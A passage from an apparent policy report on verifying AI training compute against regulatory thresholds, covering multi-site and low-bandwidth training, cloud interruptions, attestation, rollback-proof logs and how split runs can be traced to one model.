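There is less evidence about long distances. Epoch AI mentions an NVIDIA test in May 2025 that trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Sevilla and Troynikov calculate what a much larger run would need. Their design would place 23 data centres near American gas power plants with spare capacity, join them with 4,800 km of dedicated fibre, and train a model with 72 trillion weights. The run would use 10 gigawatts and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

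The sites would update the weights about every five seconds, and the design allows 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds, for the exchange between sites. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending the results takes most of the rest and requires 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Sevilla and Troynikov estimate that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. They still expect developers to prefer single large campuses while enough power is available, and to use several sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

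Training runs that recruit volunteers' computers over the public internet are growing about twentyfold a year but are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

### Training with occasional updates

Synchronous training needs very fast links because the sites exchange results at every update. Google researchers have tested a method that needs much slower ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works:

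1. Each group of chips, which may be a whole site, holds its own copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data without waiting for the others.
2. The software divides the weights into 24 fragments. At each step every site sends one fragment to a central program, the "syncer", so it takes 24 steps to send the whole model.
3. The syncer waits for a minimum number of sites, which can be as low as one, and then for a short grace period. It combines the changes that the sites have made to the fragment, giving more weight to sites that processed more tokens.
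4. The syncer sends the new fragment back. Each site overwrites its own version with it and continues training.

The sites therefore hold slightly different models at any moment. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, reports that the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. This was more than 20 times faster than synchronous training over the same links. The paper calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large synchronous run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

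The method also lets sites with different chips contribute to one run. In a test with a model of 2 billion weights, four groups used one generation of TPU and four used another, and the slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest. The resulting model scored about as well as one trained with all the groups waiting for one another. Waiting would have left the chips idle 16% of the time.

Groups can join partway through by copying the model from a group already training. In another test, the team raised the number of groups from 4 to 16 for part of the run, to imitate using chips that fall idle at night, and finished in 62% of the time. A list of the sites in such a run could change during the day.

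The largest model that Douillard and colleagues compared on benchmarks with a conventionally trained one had 9 billion weights, about a 45th of Llama 3 405B. They found that the method comes closer to conventional training as models grow, which suggests it could work at frontier scale, but they haven't shown that it does.

### The example run on four sites

Suppose the developer puts 2,500 of the example's 10,000 chips at each of four sites and trains for the same 100 days. Each site performs

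2,500 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 100 days × 86,400 s/day ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Attestation of each co-located cluster would show four facilities, each with 2,500 chips and a peak of 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A verifier who also measured utilisation at each site would calculate 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP for each, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A record of the job would show one run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which passed the threshold on day 29.

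Splitting a run matters most near a threshold. Four sites of 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s each would have fallen outside the cluster rule in President Biden's order, which applied to a single data centre. Together, at 40% of peak, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. In Epoch AI's design, by contrast, the average site would perform over 2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 20 times the American threshold for a model, so counting site by site would still reveal a very large run. A May 2026 study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also concludes that distributed training weakens rules based on cluster size.

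A verifier who wants to keep the physical unit could widen it to include every site with a fast enough link, or treat each site separately and require the developer to explain everything that enters or leaves it. The difficulty of either approach depends on how much data the sites have to exchange.

If the model has 400 billion two-byte weights and every update uses 16 million tokens, the run consists of 900,000 updates, one every 9.6 seconds. In synchronous training, each of the four sites sends 1.5 times the size of the model per update, or 1.2 terabytes. With Decoupled DiLoCo's settings, each site sends a 24th as much. Shortening each number from 16 bits to 4 would cut the traffic by another factor of four, and Douillard and colleagues found that this hardly harmed a small model.

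| | Synchronous | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average traffic out of each site | 1,000 Gbit/s | 42 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
| Above the BIS proposal's 300 Gbit/s? | Yes | No | No |
| Traffic from all four sites in 100 days | 4,300 petabytes | 180 petabytes | 45 petabytes |
| Hard drives to store it, at Cankaya and colleagues' prices | €67 million | €2.8 million | €0.7 million |

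The synchronous run would need far faster links than its average data rate suggests. Each site would have to send data at about 20,000 Gbit/s to finish each exchange within 5% of the time between updates, as in Epoch AI's design.

### Widening the physical unit

If a rule treated all sites with links above 300 Gbit/s as one cluster, the synchronous version of the example would be a cluster of 10,000 chips. The verifier could attest the chips at each site and combine the lists.

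Such a rule would also join sites that never work together. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Microsoft wants this network to support training across distant regions, according to Epoch AI, but it could carry other traffic too. All the regions the network connects would count as one cluster, and a list of their chips would describe Microsoft's total capacity without showing which chips had trained which model.

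Decoupled DiLoCo would force the verifier to lower the limit, to about 10 Gbit/s for the 4-bit version of the example. That is the speed of the ordinary enterprise internet connection that Epoch AI uses for comparison. Smaller models would require an even lower limit. If the rule also counted two sites as connected whenever a chain of other sites joined them, as President Biden's order did for machines, it would treat most of the world's data centres as one cluster.

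A low bandwidth limit is also harder to check. A developer could replace one 10 Gbit/s link with ten 1 Gbit/s links, so the verifier would have to find and add up every connection that leaves each building. If a training method needs little bandwidth, the cluster would have to be widened to include all the chips in a company or country. An inventory of those chips would still give a ceiling on the available compute, but it would no longer identify a run.

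### Treating each site as an island

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, proposes a system for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. Network taps hash the traffic that crosses a guarded boundary, and a secure facility later checks samples of it, much as in Cankaya and colleagues' proposal. The verifier should be able to recompute almost everything that leaves the boundary from what went in.

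The boundary can enclose as few as several hundred chips when they are answering users' requests. Training requires a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much busier links inside it. A reader asked in the comments whether the proposal would forbid training across data centres, and suggested that it might not if the verifier monitored every site and checked that the hash of the data leaving one site matched the hash of the data arriving at the next.

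The author, Naci, called multi-site runs a tricky edge case because the sites exchange so much data and the links between them are hard to secure. He suggested treating each data centre separately and requiring the developer to explain all traffic to and from it. To avoid recording all of that traffic, the verifier could passively tap the fibres and sample them at random, so that the developer couldn't predict which link the verifier would check or when. He didn't consider the problem urgent because he expected very large clusters to remove the need for pre-training across data centres. Google's practice already counts against that expectation, at least for neighbouring buildings, and Epoch AI expects developers to spread training across sites again at the largest scales.

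Recording becomes much easier as traffic falls. Cankaya and colleagues cite existing devices that rewrite traffic at 100 Gbit/s, so at 42 Gbit/s the verifier could record everything instead of sampling. Such devices delay the data slightly, but Decoupled DiLoCo tolerates delays of a step or two.

Checking each item takes more compute, though, because sites that communicate less do more work between exchanges. To check what a site sent after one synchronous update, the verifier has to repeat 9.6 seconds of work by 2,500 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. A fragment in Decoupled DiLoCo reflects 24 steps of local training, so checking it takes about 160 chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 100 similar chips would need about 1.6 hours for that check, compared with four minutes for the synchronous update.

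The verifier also needs the site's weights and optimizer state from the start of those 24 steps, and these never cross the boundary in full. The developer would have to save them and commit to their hashes, so the island approach depends on checkpoints, the same evidence the logical unit relies on.

Monitoring every declared site could expose a hidden one. Suppose a run uses four sites, but the developer declares only the three that the verifier monitors. The verifier combines the fragments that the three sites sent out, using the declared method, and compares the result with the fragment that came back. The two won't match, because the real one includes the fourth site's work. For this check, the verifier must repeat the merging step exactly and have taps at all three sites. Evading it by sending the updates through radio signals or power lines would be hard, because the draft's target is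 to keep such channels below a few thousand bits per second, and the example needs about 10 billion.

Another reader objected that exact repetition is much harder for training than for answering requests. Naci, replying to a related question, said verification should probably start with answering requests and rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. Douillard and colleagues have solved part of the problem for their own method. The order in which updates arrive depends on network delays and hardware failures, so their software logs it on an "event tape". When they replay the tape, the sites merge the same fragments at the same steps and produce weights identical to the last bit.

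### What a job record needs at several sites

Shavit's Theorem 1 applies to chips wherever they are, so spreading a run over four sites doesn't help a developer avoid detection as long as inspectors sample chips from all four. If the job is the unit of attestation, the difficulty is joining the records from the four sites.

The four sites first need a common identifier, or the verifier would see four separate jobs of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP each. A hash of the starting weights would work, because all the sites in Decoupled DiLoCo begin with the same copy. A site that joins later would record the hash of the state it copied from another site, which would link it to the same run.

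The verifier also has to put events at different sites in order. Google's software does this with "vector clocks", lists in which each site records its own step number and the latest one it has for every other site. The sites attach these lists to their messages, so anyone with the messages can work out which update came first.

However, a vector clock doesn't measure elapsed time, which the verifier needs to check whether the claimed work was possible. The verifier could send the same fresh nonce to all four sites at once and log when the signed replies arrived. A site of 2,500 chips can perform at most 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so a claim above that rate between two rounds would mean that undeclared chips had taken part. Simultaneous rounds would also prevent the developer from moving a chip between sites to get it counted twice.

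In synchronous training, all sites hold identical weights after each update, so one checkpoint describes the whole run. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites never all hold identical weights at once. To save a checkpoint, the syncer saves the shared version and marks its next messages, and each site saves its own copy when the mark arrives. The checkpoint is therefore a set of files saved at slightly different times, plus any messages still in transit. The job's record would have to hash the whole set as one entry.

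A verifier who treated every distinct set of weights as a separate model would again count four runs. A better rule would assign two copies to the same run if their updates flow into a common later version. The lineage then branches and rejoins at every exchange, and a shared version has several parents. The transcript also needs the event tape. If an inspector finds a shard from the second site, it will match that site's training history, but not the first site's or the syncer's.

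Petrie and Aarne's session logs already handle the merging. After the first few exchanges, each site's log would list the sessions of all 10,000 chips, and by the end each would show about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier has to merge the four logs, as it does the logs of separate shards, because adding their totals would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold. If a site lost its connection for a day and then restarted from another site's copy, its 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP for that day would never reach the model or appear in the other sites' logs.

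If the sites are in different countries, no single authority can inspect them all. Each government would have to accept signatures from the others' chips and agree on the job identifier, the nonces and the rule for merging. The governments could exchange hashes and session logs without sharing the weights or the data. But matching hashes would reveal which foreign sites a company was using for a model, and some governments might consider that sensitive.

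Suppose the country that hosts the fourth site refuses to take part. The other three could still prove 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold, and the merged fragments would show that someone else had contributed. The event tape could help them estimate how much, because it records the number of tokens each site processed. If the tape recorded 3.6 trillion tokens for the fourth site, the formula 6 × P × D would yield the missing 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer's own software writes the tape, but the syncer uses the token counts to weight each site's changes, so a number altered afterwards would no longer reproduce the merged weights. A false count would pass this check only if the developer had also used it during training, which would have made the model somewhat worse.

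## What happens when a cloud moves or interrupts the job?

A developer who rents chips from a cloud provider usually doesn't choose the individual machines. The provider's scheduler assigns them, and during the run it can replace machines, change how many the job uses, move the job to another region or stop it to make room for someone else's. Companies that own their data centres manage their own jobs in much the same way.

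### How schedulers treat a large job

Hardware faults cause most of the changes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Another 47 interruptions were planned, for firmware upgrades or changes to settings and data. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to step in only three times.

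The simplest response to a failed server is to stop the whole job, swap the server and restart every chip from the last checkpoint. This works badly on very large clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job of that size at Meta would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for training. Finding a replacement alone could take five minutes, so Meta can keep a few idle servers ready as "warm" standbys. ByteDance also uses standbys. When its system can't quickly find the faulty machine, it removes the whole group under suspicion, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), so one fault can change far more hardware than the part that broke.

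Newer systems let the job shrink instead of stopping. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Salpekar et al., 2025) describes a system that divides the GPUs into replicas, groups of thousands that each hold a full copy of the model. If a chip fails, only its replica stops, and the job continues on the others in a "shrink phase". The recovering replica copies the latest state from other GPUs and rejoins. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. Google did something similar for *Gemini 2.5*. Hardware failed several times an hour, and the job continued at about 97% of full speed while the failed group of chips recovered.

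Cloud providers also have commercial reasons to move or stop jobs. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Microsoft scheduling service that treats the company's GPUs worldwide as one pool. It can pause a job, copy its state to another cluster or region, and resume at the same point in the program. The paper sketches three service levels. A Premium job would almost never be stopped for other work and would get about 95% of the time it would have on dedicated chips. A Standard job would get about 70%, and a Basic job whatever was left over. At these rates the example run would take up to 105 days on Premium and 143 on Standard. A company training a frontier model would probably pay for Premium or reserve its own chips, so such interruptions matter more for smaller runs.

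Singularity can also shrink a job to fewer GPUs without changing the number of workers in the training program. Workers are processes that normally control one GPU each, but four of them can take turns on a single GPU. A verifier who used the number of workers as the number of chips in the European Commission's hardware formula would then overestimate the FLOP by a factor of four.

### What a record of the cluster shows

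A verifier who attests only the cluster would see each event as a change in hardware, or would see nothing.

| Event | Chips | Links | What a fresh attestation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby replaces a failed server | Eight new serial numbers | New connections to one server | Nearly the same cluster |
| Job shrinks | Fewer | Some gone | A smaller cluster |
| Job grows again | Old chips, standbys or both | Restored or new | A larger cluster |
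| Job moves to another region | All new | All new | An unrelated cluster |
| Scheduler gives the chips to another job | Unchanged | Unchanged | The same cluster |

A move and a preemption are the most misleading events, because every report is valid but none shows which model the chips worked on.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* explains that optical switches connect racks of 64 chips and can rearrange the connections in milliseconds, without anyone touching a cable. The scheduler can therefore assemble a job's machine from racks anywhere in the pod. A pod of the latest generation has 144 racks, so it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips and keep 16 racks as spares. A verifier would do better to attest the whole pod than the racks a job is using, because the pod's contents change only when engineers repair something.

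The scheduler's job number doesn't reliably identify a training run either. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on language models with up to 40 billion weights, says that the team had to submit a new job to the queue after every error. One training run therefore appears in the scheduler's records as a series of jobs, and only the model state connects them.

Re-attesting the cluster after every interruption would be a lot of work. At Meta's rate, which counts planned stops as well as failures, the example run would be interrupted about 530 times in 100 days, or once every four and a half hours. Collecting a fresh report from each of the 10,000 chips every time would produce 5.3 million reports. If one report in a thousand failed falsely, about ten false alarms would delay each restart.

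Checking only the replacements would take much less work. About 370 of the interruptions would come from hardware problems. If a standby with eight GPUs took over each time, the verifier would need about 3,000 reports over the whole run and could expect three false alarms. The verifier would still have to recheck some of the other chips at random, because someone might have altered them since the start.

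These estimates depend on the failure rate, which varies a lot. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, which would mean about 290 interruptions for the example run. Their figure of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs is almost three times as high per server, assuming eight GPUs per server.

A firmware upgrade during planned maintenance changes the measurements that a chip signs. The verifier needs reference values for both versions and a record of when each server switched, or it would mistake the upgrade for tampering.

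### Resuming a job step by step

If the job is the unit of attestation, its record has to survive every stop. A workable procedure could combine Petrie and Aarne's session logs, which list how much work each chip contributed, with the key release that confidential computing companies already use. Suppose the cloud stops the example run at the end of day 40 and resumes it on other machines:

1. The chips finish the current update, so that no messages are still in transit. Singularity reaches such a point within two updates.
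2. Each chip encrypts and saves its shard and optimizer state, and the software computes one hash covering all the files.
3. The chips merge their session logs and sign the total, 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, together with the checkpoint's hash and the hash of the previous entry in the record.
4. The new machines answer a fresh nonce with signed reports. Each report includes a temporary public key that the machine has just generated inside its protected memory.
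5. A key broker, a server that holds the checkpoint's decryption key, checks the reports. It then encrypts the key so that only those machines can read it.
6. The new machines decrypt the checkpoint, check its hash, load the old logs and begin new sessions. They sign an opening entry that names the checkpoint as its parent.

The record then lists the chips used before and after the stop, linked by the checkpoint's hash, so a verifier can see that the second cluster continued the work of the first.

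A crash leaves no time for the first three steps, so the job falls back to its last checkpoint. The surviving chips can still sign for the work they did since that checkpoint. A failed chip can't, but if it saved its meter reading every hour, the missing work would be at most about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which is negligible.

The job would have to save much more often than the daily entries in the example. With an interruption every four and a half hours on average, it would run for a full day uninterrupted only about once in 200 attempts. Frequent saving need not slow training much, since Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint at every update with less than 0.9% overhead.

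Elastic training leaves less time for checks. At Meta, a recovering replica of thousands of GPUs copies the model from healthy GPUs within tens of seconds, so the check can't rely on withholding the key to a stored checkpoint. The healthy GPUs, or a broker acting for them, would have to approve the recovering GPUs before sending any weights. One solution is to attest standbys while they are idle. ByteDance's standbys already run self-tests before joining a job, and the system could collect their attestation reports at the same time, then ask for a quick confirmation when a standby joins.

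The key release proves where the job continued only if nobody can decrypt the checkpoint any other way. A customer protecting its weights from a cloud provider can safely hold the key, but a developer under inspection could use its own copy to continue the run on unattested chips. To prevent this, the chips running the job would have to generate the key inside protected hardware and share it only with a broker that the developer doesn't control. Developers would have good reason to object, because they couldn't read their own checkpoints without the broker's consent, and an interrupted run couldn't resume while the broker was offline.

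A less strict arrangement would leave the key with the developer and rely on weight snapshots and inspections to find chips that continued the run without being recorded. This would give weaker evidence, but the developer could accept it without giving up control of its model.

### The nearest existing standards

Two specifications cover parts of this procedure. Both come from OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, so neither started as a neutral standard.

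Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how the Weight Custody Manifest lets a model's builder keep the weights encrypted until a customer's machine proves that it meets conditions the builder has signed. The broker sends a single-use challenge. The machine's processor binds the challenge to a measurement of the running software and a transport key, as does its GPU if the builder requires it. The broker checks the signatures, certificates and freshness before releasing the decryption key, much as in steps 4 and 5. The builder can also withdraw access if conditions change.

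OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. The public test suite is weaker evidence, because its 91 cases check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The standard is also designed to protect a model's builder from customers, whereas a verifier needs protection from the builder.

TRACE is a format for signed records of what an AI system did. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the format's page on the Python package index, includes a sample record for an AI agent that handles payments. The record contains the agent's identity, a hash of the model's weights, the hardware platform, a measurement of the software, the policy in force and a hash of the agent's tool calls. It also points to an entry in a public registry where people can add records but not remove them.

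A training job could keep the same identity when it moved, and the hash of the weights could identify a checkpoint. But the sample has no field for the FLOP used so far, the parent checkpoint or the previous record. Without these, a verifier who collected 100 TRACE records from a run would have 100 separate statements that a machine held particular weights.

OPAQUE (2026) lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as founding collaborators on TRACE. NVIDIA isn't listed, although the format supports its H100. OPAQUE has handed the project to the Linux Foundation so that no single company decides what counts as proof. This should make it easier to add fields for training, though the announcement focuses on agents and other confidential workloads and doesn't mention plans to add them.

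A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, addresses changing machines more directly. In ordinary attestation, new evidence can lead to a new result, which can disrupt every system that relies on the old one. The draft lets a key broker or similar service check the evidence and then issue the workload a stable identity document, so nothing changes for the systems it communicates with. A training job could keep one identity across hundreds of machine replacements. But the document would prove only that the current machines had passed the check. A developer could give the same identity to a job that had loaded an older checkpoint or a different model.

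Neither the Weight Custody Manifest, as Help Net Security describes it, nor the TRACE sample includes a way to prove that a restarted job has loaded its *latest* state.

### Why an old total must not pass for the latest

A restarted chip keeps no record of the run. It loads the checkpoint and the FLOP total from storage that the developer or the cloud controls, and an old entry still has a valid signature. A fresh nonce proves that the chip is responding now, but not that the files it loaded are recent. Security researchers call the missing property state continuity, meaning that a program resumes from its latest state, not an earlier one that someone has restored.

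Suppose the example run has reached 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP on day 50 and 2.1 × 10^25 on day 60. If the signatures covered the weights and the total separately, the developer could present the weights from day 60 with the total from day 50. Signing them together, as in step 3, prevents this. The developer could still reload the checkpoint from day 50, train a second version from it and show the verifier only the record of that version. That record would omit the ten days of work on the first version, 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could use this unreported work to compare several versions and keep the best, or to train the second version on text generated by the first.

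To prevent this, the hardware needs a memory that the developer can't roll back. The simplest is a counter that only goes up, as in a secure FLOP meter. Each new entry in the record raises the counter by one, and at restart the chip accepts only the entry whose number matches the counter. Researchers have developed this idea in three steps, each better suited to a training job than the last.

Memoir, published in 2011 by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, protects a program on one machine. It keeps the program's encrypted state on an ordinary disk and a hash of the program's history in a small protected memory. After a restart, the program accepts only state that matches the hash. A crash could leave the state and the hash mismatched, so Memoir lets the program repeat its last request and reach the same result. Memoir is little use to a training job that moves to another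 machine, because the hash stays in the old one.

In ROTE, published in 2017 by a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, a group of machines keep counters for one another, so an attacker would have to reset the whole group to rewind one member. ROTE also reports that the memory behind Intel's built-in counters wore out after about a million writes. Saving every update of the example run would take 900,000 writes.

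Nimble, a 2023 design from Microsoft researchers and university colleagues, is a log that runs as a cloud service. Several protected programs, called endorsers, each store the hash of the latest entry, and a new entry counts once a majority have accepted it. A restarted program requests the latest hash from the endorsers and includes a fresh nonce, so nobody can replay an old response. Nimble has a procedure for replacing endorsers without losing the hash of the latest entry.

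Nimble suits a training job best because its memory is outside the job's cluster and doesn't depend on which chips the job uses next. The load would be small, since even a checkpoint every 15 minutes would add only 9,600 entries over the example run. The verifier would have to ensure that the developer couldn't restart most of the endorsers at once, for example by placing them with several independent organisations. Two governments that distrust each other could each run some of the endorsers, but either could then block new entries if these needed both governments' agreement.

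### Honest rollbacks

Engineers also return to old checkpoints for good reasons. A silent hardware error may corrupt the weights, or a change to the program may make training unstable. One job on 1,000 GPUs restarted so often that it ran in 28 separate stretches over ten days (Wan et al.). After a manual restart, ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several updates to confirm that the changed program reproduces the earlier results exactly.

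Rollbacks can also discard a lot of work. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, suspected numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which Salpekar and colleagues traced to seven servers. Some of the investigations took days, and the operator may have to discard any training done on corrupted weights during that time. About 4.5% of the updates computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeats or rollbacks.

To the chips, an honest rollback looks the same as a dishonest one, since both load an old checkpoint with a valid signature. A rule that simply banned old checkpoints would make honest training impossible. The log can allow them if it keeps growing while the model goes back. In the example, the developer finds on day 51 that a faulty chip corrupted the weights and returns to the checkpoint from day 50:

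| Log entry | Event | Model state comes from | FLOP performed | FLOP retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Checkpoint, day 50 | Entry 49 | 1.728 × 10^25 | 1.728 × 10^25 |
| 51 | Checkpoint, day 51 | Entry 50 | 1.763 × 10^25 | 1.763 × 10^25 |
| 52 | Rollback | Entry 50 | 1.763 × 10^25 | 1.728 × 10^25 |
| 53 | Checkpoint, day 52 | Entry 52 | 1.797 × 10^25 | 1.763 × 10^25 |

Because hashes chain the log entries together, the developer can't remove entry 51 after returning to an earlier checkpoint. Restoring the checkpoint lowers the total work retained to its value at that checkpoint, but the total work performed never falls. To hide the abandoned day, the developer would have to keep it out of the log from the start, and the chips' own meters would then show more work than the log.

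The developer should also log a reason for each rollback, though the verifier can't always confirm it. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's system repeated about 0.25% of updates because it flagged them as possibly corrupted, and only 6% of those flags proved right. The verifier could ask the developer to keep some abandoned checkpoints and repeat the suspect update in a trusted cluster. It could also compare the share of discarded work with that of similar runs, and expect more explanation from a developer who discarded 30% of its updates than from one who discarded 5%.

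The amounts are usually small. Suppose the cloud stops the example run five times without warning, and each stop loses three hours of work since the last checkpoint:

5 × 3 h × 3,600 s/h × 10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The run takes 15 hours longer, and the chips perform 3.48 × 10^25 FLOP, of which the run keeps 3.46 × 10^25. Both figures round to 3.5 × 10^25 at the two significant digits the EU asks for. If the run discarded 4.5% of its updates, as Gemini 2.5 did, the extra work would be about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times as much as in this case.

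The log should still record small losses of work. Five short stops account for a 0.6% gap between the chips' meters and the final model's total. If the log didn't record them, a developer could blame lost work for a gap of any size.

### Who signs when the cloud controls the hardware

When a developer trains on its own chips, it controls both the machines and the training program. A cloud splits this control between two companies, and neither can vouch for the whole record:

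- The chips sign their identity, firmware and FLOP readings with keys from the manufacturer.
- The cloud provider signs the placement record, which states which chips worked for which customer and when, and why a job stopped. The developer usually can't see enough of the provider's fleet to do this.
- The developer signs the checkpoint hashes, their parents and the reasons for rollbacks. The provider may not know which model the customer is training.
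- The operators of the log sign the order of the entries.

If the job moves between providers, the first provider has to sign the closing entry, the second has to sign the opening entry, and both entries need the same checkpoint hash. Otherwise, the verifier has records of one job that ended and another that started from a state of unknown origin.

The split helps the verifier in two ways. First, Shukla and colleagues say that Singularity charges customers only for the GPU time they use, so the provider has a bill to compare with the FLOP readings. A provider that understated a customer's use in its placement record would have to lose revenue or keep a second set of books. Second, the developer has no physical access to the machines. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the key from the chip, and extracting a key is much harder when the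 chip is in someone else's building. The provider does have that access, so inspectors should concentrate on its premises.

Confidential computing makes it harder for a cloud provider to move a job. Singularity can move any job without the customer's help because its software intercepts every call to the GPU and copies the job's memory. A confidential virtual machine is meant to keep the provider out of that memory. Either the customer's own program would have to save the checkpoints, or the copying software would have to run inside the protected environment, where the chips could measure and report it.

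Much of this benefit disappears when the cloud and the developer are the same company. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so one company would sign both the placement record and the checkpoint hashes, and no customer would check a bill. The chips' signatures would also be weaker evidence, because Google designs the chips. For such a company, the verifier would need outside organisations to run most of the log's endorsers and an independent way to examine the chips' firmware.

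## What happens when one run is declared as several jobs?

A run can end up with many job numbers by accident, when it moves between machines, or on purpose, when a developer ends a job and starts another with the same model. In both cases, the accuracy of a FLOP total taken from job records depends on the rule for where a job begins and ends. If the developer alone sets those boundaries, the developer also controls the total that the verifier compares with the threshold.

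### The example run as four jobs

Suppose the developer stops the example run every 25 days and declares the next stretch as a new job. Each job performs

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 25 days × 86,400 s/day ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Jobs 2 to 4 each load the previous job's final checkpoint, including the optimizer state, so the model on day 100 is the same as if training had never stopped.

| Job | Days | Starting weights | FLOP in this job | FLOP behind the model at the end |
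|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–25 | Random | 8.6 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 26–50 | Final checkpoint of job 1 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 51–75 | Final checkpoint of job 2 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 76–100 | Final checkpoint of job 3 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |

A verifier who compares each job separately with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP finds nothing to report, while one who follows the lineage finds that the model passed the threshold on day 29, the fourth day of job 2. EU law uses the cumulative figure, so a regulator can apply the law only if the evidence connects the jobs.

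A record of the cluster would show the same 10,000 serial numbers in use for 100 days. With measured utilisation, it would also give the right total, 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But four unrelated models trained one after another, each below the threshold, would leave the same record. The record gives the verifier a reason to ask what the chips were doing, but the verifier has to examine the models to find out.

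### Seeds, parents and plans

In 2023, Shavit considered a developer who reports one long run as many short ones, each supposedly "initialized" where the last one ended. He proposed requiring the developer to generate the starting weights of every run from a short random seed, using a known generator. The verifier can then run the generator with the same seed and compare the weights.

A trained checkpoint can't pass this test. A 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 different sets of starting weights, while a single shard of a large model has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values. The chance that some seed generates the weights from day 25 is therefore negligible, so job 1 would pass and the other three would fail. The test also rules out the simplest false explanation for a weight snapshot, that the shard was only the random starting point of a run that had not begun.

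On its own, though, the seed rule rejects a lot of honest work. A company that adapts a finished model to answer medical questions starts from trained weights, which no short seed could generate. Under a strict seed rule, it would have to repeat the pre-training. If the company trained the original model itself, it could attach the old transcript and present the fine-tuning as the last part of one run, but a company that downloaded the weights has no transcript to attach.

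Inheritance solves this by giving each job two permitted ways to begin. The opening entry in its record contains either a seed or the hash of a parent checkpoint. With a seed, the count starts at zero. With a parent, it starts at the parent's total:

total for the new checkpoint = total for its parent + FLOP of the job.

If the company fine-tunes the example model with 1% of the original computation, the new model's total is 3.49 × 10^25 FLOP, including the 3.5 × 10^23 the company added. If an opening hash matches no seed, recorded checkpoint or published model, the verifier knows that some history is missing and can ask for it. The receipts proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would carry the total forward automatically. A signed log could do the same if developers could not restore an older, smaller total.

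Shavit proposes that developers commit to their settings and data in advance, as a guard against forged transcripts. This commitment can also help show that a job is only part of a run. If the developer of the example run logged a hash of its dataset before day 1, that hash would cover 14.4 trillion tokens, of which job 1 used only 3.6 trillion. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, so a job that stops with the rate still high also looks unfinished.

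Developers can change plans for good reasons, however, such as extending a run because the model is still improving. A broken plan is therefore weak evidence that the developer intended to split the run, but the inherited total is correct regardless of intent.

### How much extra training should count

Inheritance shows how much computation went into a model, but the law must still specify when extra training creates new duties. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, warn that a developer could train a model in two rounds that each stay below a threshold. The BIS proposal left the same gap.

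California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left a gap of this kind. It covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but apparently only if the parent model had already passed 10^26. On that reading, the bill would not have covered a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned with 5 × 10^25, although the total was 1.4 × 10^26.

Pistillo and Villalobos think that counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, because it usually costs less than 1% of pre-training and a great many people do it. They propose counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation, whether in one job or in several. The figure comes from a scaling law, an observed relationship between computation and a model's prediction error. The error falls roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in the error is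 about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2%, which requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original computation, an increase of 14.4%. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, they put the cost of that much fine-tuning at over $15 million, which few individuals or small laboratories could pay.

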